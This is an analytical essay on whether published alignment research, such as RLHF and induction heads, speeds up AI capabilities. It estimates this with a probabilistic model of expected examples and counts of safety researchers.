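1. Research aimed at one problem should usually advance that problem more than a neighbouring one, so alignment research should mostly advance alignment.
2. The record fits this. Chan thought that "very few (if not zero)" capabilities insights had come from alignment work.
3. Someone who thinks the harm is common should be able to name cases. Fear of drawing attention to them is a poor reason for silence, because a few clear cases would persuade many researchers to publish less. A trusted third party could check any case that was too dangerous to print.
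4. Leake might answer that such a small community wouldn't have produced many cases. But then it wouldn't have produced much good alignment research either. If anything, a small field should find good results more easily, because fewer people have already taken the easy ones.
5. So anyone who thinks publication does more harm than good must believe that nearly all alignment research is either useless or really capabilities research, and should defend that belief directly.

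Chan guessed that he and Leake disagreed most about how much useful alignment research exists. His phrase "if not zero", about capabilities insights, slightly overstated his case, since a year earlier he and Marius Hobbhahn had cited two papers on new architectures that drew on the discovery of induction heads.

The comments also raised a much bigger possible example, RLHF. One commenter wrote that it had let OpenAI turn odd text predictors into a very useful product, and Leake herself mentioned the possibility of research backfiring "the way RLHF did". Another commenter doubted the example and pointed to Christiano's defence of his work. Someone else thought RLHF made models less capable, since models without it can play chess very well. The participants disagreed about whether RLHF, the most famous candidate, counted as an example, so they had not agreed that there were none.

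### What missing examples can show

Missing examples count against harm only as far as harm would have produced examples that people could see. Fresh snow without wolf tracks is good evidence that no wolf has passed, but bare rock without tracks is almost no evidence. Applying this to alignment research requires an estimate of how many examples to expect:

expected examples = s × N × r × d

Here s is alignment researchers' share of all AI researchers, and N is the number of major advances. The relative rate, r, is the number of major advances an average alignment researcher makes divided by the number an average AI researcher makes. The last factor, d, is the chance that outsiders can trace an advance to its source. If the advances are independent and each has only a small chance of coming from alignment research, the chance of seeing no examples is about e^(−expected examples).

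The 2023 estimates were 300 full-time technical safety researchers and 100,000 people working on machine learning, so s is 0.003. Suppose there have been 100 major advances and outsiders can trace the origin of each one.

| Relative rate per alignment researcher | Expected examples | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the average | 0.03 | 97% |
| The average | 0.3 | 74% |
| Ten times the average | 3 | 5% |

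An empty list would therefore be good evidence that alignment researchers don't advance capabilities at ten times the average rate, because it is 15 times as likely at the average rate as at ten times that rate. But it would be weak evidence that they do so at a tenth of the average rate rather than at the average rate itself, because it is only 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate.

The figure of 100 advances is arbitrary. With 30 advances, even the tenfold rate would produce no examples 41% of the time. At the average rate, we would expect three examples from a list of 1,000 lesser advances, but these are harder to trace, so d would be lower.

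A list of major advances can't reveal the small harms that worried Leake, but their total is probably limited. Suppose alignment researchers had made up 0.3% of the field for ten years and contributed to capabilities at the average rate, through thousands of minor ideas that nobody could trace. If progress depended only on the number of people contributing, they would have brought powerful AI forward by 0.3% of ten years, or about 11 days. The untraceable harm could be much larger only if they had been far more productive than average without anyone noticing. Leake would probably object even to the 11 days, because she wrote that the direction of an effect matters more than its size.

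### Counting the researchers

Both 2023 figures are rough. The 100,000 was a guess, supported by attendance of 30,000 at one machine-learning conference in 2021. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) gives a newer count of safety researchers, with about 600 full-time equivalents doing technical work at 67 organisations and another 500 working on non-technical subjects such as policy. Its author had estimated 300 technical researchers for 2022.

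The author looked at each organisation's staff page, LinkedIn and research output, then made an intuitive guess. The count leaves out people who spend only part of their time on safety. One reader noticed that the new edition had raised the estimates for past years and inferred that the true current number might be 50% to 100% higher than the new count. The author replied that the increase came partly from adding organisations and partly from a simpler method, which uses each organisation's current staff count for every year since its founding.

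Olson (2026) gives a rough estimate of a similar order of magnitude in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. She wrote that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred.

The rest of the field has grown too. Another reader of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* suggested that the number of capabilities researchers was rising by 30% to 40% a year, compared with 21% for technical safety researchers. At 30% a year, the 100,000 people of 2023 would have grown to about 170,000 by 2025. The next table repeats the calculation with these figures, keeping the total at 100 but assuming that outsiders can trace only half the advances.

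| Safety researchers among all researchers | Advances that outsiders can trace | Expected examples at the average rate | Chance of none at the average rate | Chance of none at ten times the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 of 100,000 | All | 0.30 | 74% | 5% |
| 300 of 100,000 | Half | 0.15 | 86% | 22% |
| 600 of 100,000 | All | 0.60 | 55% | 0.2% |
| 600 of 100,000 | Half | 0.30 | 74% | 5% |
| 600 of 170,000 | All | 0.35 | 70% | 3% |
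| 600 of 170,000 | Half | 0.18 | 84% | 17% |

In every row, we would most likely see no examples even if the rate were average. Using the 2025 head count also makes the list look more informative than it is, because most of the advances under discussion came when the field was smaller. The author's method gives about 50 safety researchers for 2015, but someone who was around at the time would have guessed 30 at most.

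The choice of comparison group matters far more than the exact number of safety researchers. In a separate discussion, one commenter argued that most people with machine-learning PhDs don't meaningfully advance capabilities, because they work on methods that more general models soon make obsolete. If only 10,000 of the 100,000 work on anything relevant to leading models, 300 safety researchers are 3% of the group. At the group's average rate, they would be expected to produce three examples, and the chance of their producing none would be only 5%.

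Another commenter on Leake's post assumed that more than ten people were directly trying to improve capabilities for every one working on safety. At exactly ten to one, safety researchers would make up 9% of the total, and if they advanced capabilities at the same rate per person as the others, they would account for about nine of the 100 advances. An empty list would then be very strong evidence that they advance capabilities much less than people who are trying to. This claim is weaker than it may sound, since it would be surprising if people trying to improve capabilities did no better at it than people who weren't.

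### One or two accepted examples

The list is empty only if RLHF doesn't belong on it. To see how much that matters, suppose someone begins by treating the three relative rates as equally likely, each with a probability of one third. With λ for the expected number of examples, the chance of seeing exactly k is

P(k) = λ^k · e^(−λ) / k!

Each updated probability is the starting probability multiplied by the chance of the observed number, then rescaled so that the three add up to 100%. The table uses the 2023 head counts.

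| Accepted examples | Advances that outsiders can trace | A tenth of the average | The average | Ten times the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | All | 55% | 42% | 3% |
| None | Half | 48% | 42% | 11% |
| One | All | 7% | 55% | 37% |
| One | Half | 3% | 27% | 70% |
| Two | All | Under 1% | 13% | 87% |
| Two | Half | Under 1% | 4% | 96% |

Accepting a single example changes the answer more than doubling the number of safety researchers does. Someone who rejects RLHF as an example can reasonably think alignment researchers contribute little to capabilities. Someone who accepts it, and thinks outsiders can trace only half of all advances, should lean towards the tenfold rate. So whether Christiano and his colleagues sped up chatbots should directly affect how an alignment researcher regards the next paper.

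AI feedback is the obvious candidate for a second example, but it grew out of RLHF, so the last two rows would overstate how much evidence it adds. If one lucky choice of research programme produced both, together they provide little more evidence than one example would.

If the standard for a major advance is relaxed to admit more alignment cases, it must also be relaxed for all other research. If induction heads count, so do hundreds of architectural ideas from people with no interest in alignment. One alignment case among 100 advances corresponds to about 3.3 times the average rate, while five among 1,000 correspond to about 1.7 times, so a longer list of examples can reflect a lower rate.

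The model can also cover people who worried about AI risk, whatever they were working on, which is closer to how Ngo counts. In *What just happened?*, he calls their influence "not a subtle effect" and says that outside investigators such as Mallaby and Hao noticed it too. If the GELU, PPO, the scaling laws, GPT-3 and RLHF are five of the 100 advances, that is about 17 times what 300 people would produce at the average rate. This gives some support to Ngo's belief that such people are unusually productive. But several of them worked at OpenAI, and any group of researchers at a leading company would probably look very productive compared with 100,000 people, including many students and academics.

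Even if the list of examples is empty, the unlikely tenfold rate still matters to a decision about publishing. In the first row of the table, it has only a 3% probability but accounts for 37% of the expected harm, because the harm would be much greater at that rate. This fits one of Ngo's reasons for telling researchers to assume that their choices have wide influence. He thinks underestimating their influence is the worse mistake, because their actions then matter much more than they thought.

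### Whether the size of the community cancels out

Chan's reply to the excuse that the community is small is correct, though limited. If a community of n people produces b useful alignment results and h capabilities insights per person, its ratio of insights to results is h/b, whatever the value of n. So a community can't be harmless because it is small and still do a lot of good.

This suggests comparing the two lists with each other, which avoids the uncertain head counts. Suppose the community has published 30 results that clearly helped alignment and none that clearly helped capabilities, and that both kinds are equally easy to recognise. Then, with 95% confidence, capabilities insights make up less than about 10% of its notable results. With only five alignment results instead of 30, the limit rises to 45%. An empty list of harms is therefore reassuring only alongside a substantial list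 of benefits. Leake doubts that the list of benefits is long, and wrote that publications almost never help alignment more than capabilities.

The ratio also has to be weighted by how much each result matters. If one in ten notable results is a capabilities insight and the other nine are alignment results, publishing does net good only if a typical capabilities insight does less than nine times as much harm as a typical alignment result does good. Counting examples can't show whether that is true, since it depends on how close powerful AI is and how much of the alignment problem remains.

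Chan's opening premise has the same limitation. Research aimed at alignment may well produce more alignment than capabilities, but that doesn't show that the benefit of the alignment outweighs the harm from the capabilities. He also thought that the average person interested in alignment is a better researcher than the average capabilities researcher, though probably not better than the staff of leading companies. Greater ability should raise both h and b. If alignment researchers are more able but have produced few capabilities insights, their choice of problems probably explains it.

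One commenter argued for publishing by comparing the sizes of the two fields. If there are more than ten capabilities researchers for each safety researcher, and both groups are equally able, even moving every safety researcher into capabilities would speed up capabilities by less than 10%. The commenter compared this with a 50% loss of alignment progress if safety researchers stopped publishing. The 50% was an assumption, but other critics of Leake's post gave reasons to expect a large loss. Newcomers need published work to establish themselves, academics are unlikely to join a field that publishes nothing, and researchers who can't show their ideas to others have trouble finding out which ones are wrong.

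That calculation compares the most harm safety researchers could do with the loss from secrecy. Leake worried instead that a published idea reaches many more people who build AI than people who try to align it. That imbalance doesn't by itself show that publishing favors capabilities, because an idea that makes every reader 1% more productive speeds up both fields by 1%, however many people each employs. Publishing favors capabilities only if the idea is more useful to a capabilities researcher, or if extra time is worth more to alignment than faster work. Leake believes both, because she thinks alignment researchers need outside ideas less and alignment requires more work that has to be done in sequence.

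Chan answered her point about need by arguing that alignment researchers may need criticism from other people more than capabilities researchers do. Someone improving a model can make a change and check whether the loss falls, while alignment researchers studying deception often have no such measure.

### Why the list may be too short

Secrecy makes harm harder to see than benefit. University researchers cite the work that inspired them, so Hobbhahn and Chan could trace two architectures to induction heads. A company engineer who gets an idea from a forum post doesn't need to record it. Suppose half of all major advances come from universities, where outsiders can trace every one, and half from companies, where they can trace one in five. Then d is 0.6, and with the 2023 figures, an average rate would leave no known examples about 84% of the time.

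People who know of a case may also have reasons not to mention it. *What just happened?* describes an alignment community that was extremely afraid of criticising powerful people in public. Ngo found that he had once strongly downvoted a critical post, and he thinks he did so because he was scared of alienating OpenAI. But researchers generally like to take credit for an advance, and employees at AI companies have reasons to tell their managers that safety work improved the product. These incentives make some cases easier to find, especially when the people involved see nothing wrong with advancing capabilities.

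The delay between research and its visible effects hides much of the record. Five years passed between the 2017 paper on human preferences and the release of ChatGPT. If a field grows by 21% a year, only 39% of all its work is more than five years old, and 56% is more than three years old. Someone judging alignment research in May 2024 by its visible effects was therefore mostly judging work from before 2019 if the delay was five years, or before 2021 if it was three. If outsiders could also trace only half of the advances, a five-year delay would reduce d to about 0.19, and the list would be empty 56% of the time even at the tenfold rate.

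The field's growth also makes past totals a poor guide to future harm. At 21% a year, the number of researchers doubles roughly every 3.6 years, and each doubling period contains about as much work as all the years before it. A record with no examples might easily have one or two within four years, even if the work became no more dangerous. The kind of work has also changed, with the growth coming in work that other researchers can try on existing models. In the 2025 count, interpretability organisations have about 120 technical staff, while those still working on agent foundations, the theoretical work MIRI was known for, have about 8. Head counts may also become less informative now that AI agents can do some of the research.

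A few advances may account for most of the progress, so a record of minor cases is weak evidence about the total effect. By the estimate described earlier, the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule accounted for about nine-tenths of the explained gain in pre-training efficiency at the largest scale. A group with 0.3% of the researchers, making such advances at the average rate per researcher, would have a 99.4% chance of making neither. At ten times that rate, the chance would still be 94%. An alignment community could therefore appear harmless for decades and then publish an advance as important as the Transformer.

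Chan anticipated this argument and asked for a reason to believe it, including an explanation of why particular insights deserve so much credit when most ideas in machine learning have been useless or misleading. The pre-training estimate is part of that reason. But the benefits of alignment research may be just as concentrated in a few results, and one real solution could be worth more than everything else the field has produced, so rare large effects are a reason for secrecy only if the harmful ones are larger or more common than the beneficial ones.

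Alignment researchers also say they have withheld some ideas. Published work is still the right sample for judging Leake's request, because she asked people to withhold the kind of work they were already publishing, which left out whatever frightened them most. But it is the wrong sample for judging whether MIRI or anyone else should publish what they are holding back, since those ideas were withheld because they seemed more dangerous.

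### Ideas, computing and engineering

In the model, advances are things that somebody thinks of. Several critics of Leake's post thought this overstates the importance of ideas. Leo Gao, an alignment researcher, wrote that it is hard to come up with an idea that helps capabilities a lot, and also hard to persuade anyone to use it unless its author has a reputation for being right. He thought the valuable thing was knowing which ideas are correct. Chan similarly argued that experiments make up most of capabilities research and that nobody in the field will listen to an idea without them.

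A commenter replying to Gao gave examples from the history of deep learning. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network during training, and Adam, a popular optimiser, worked well, but arguably not for the reasons first given. A lot of clever work on Bayesian neural networks, which estimate their own uncertainty, turned out to be basically useless. The commenter added that researchers who are new to the subject, or too cautious to test their ideas, tend to overestimate how original and dangerous those ideas are.

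These points lower both the relative rate for people who post untested ideas online and the effect of each idea that gets through. Growth in computing has contributed more to language models than better algorithms have. If ideas accounted for a third of progress, the 11 days of untraceable harm would fall to about 4.

But an idea can also increase the computing available for AI by making AI products more profitable. Oliver Habryka, who had argued with Christiano about ChatGPT the year before, made this point in defence of Leake, saying people should consider how research changes what the market wants to invest in, as well as what individual researchers do with it. A count of capabilities insights would leave out that effect.

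Gao made an explicit exception for alignment researchers who work directly on capabilities. Because experiments are important, researchers with access to large models may be a related exception. By the 2025 count, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic employ about 85 technical safety researchers, or one in seven of those counted, though some readers thought the figures for DeepMind and Anthropic were too low. These researchers can test an idea on a leading model, and their employers can use the idea without waiting for it to be published.

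RLHF spread inside OpenAI in this way. OpenAI could still have built ChatGPT if RLHF's developers had published nothing, so the most important example of alignment research advancing capabilities is more evidence about the effects of doing such research at an AI company than about the effects of publishing it. Publication mattered more for AI feedback, because DeepSeek named Anthropic's published method as the source of its own. But the work that helped a rival in that case was a company's paper backed by large experiments, very different from the untested ideas that Leake asked people not to post.
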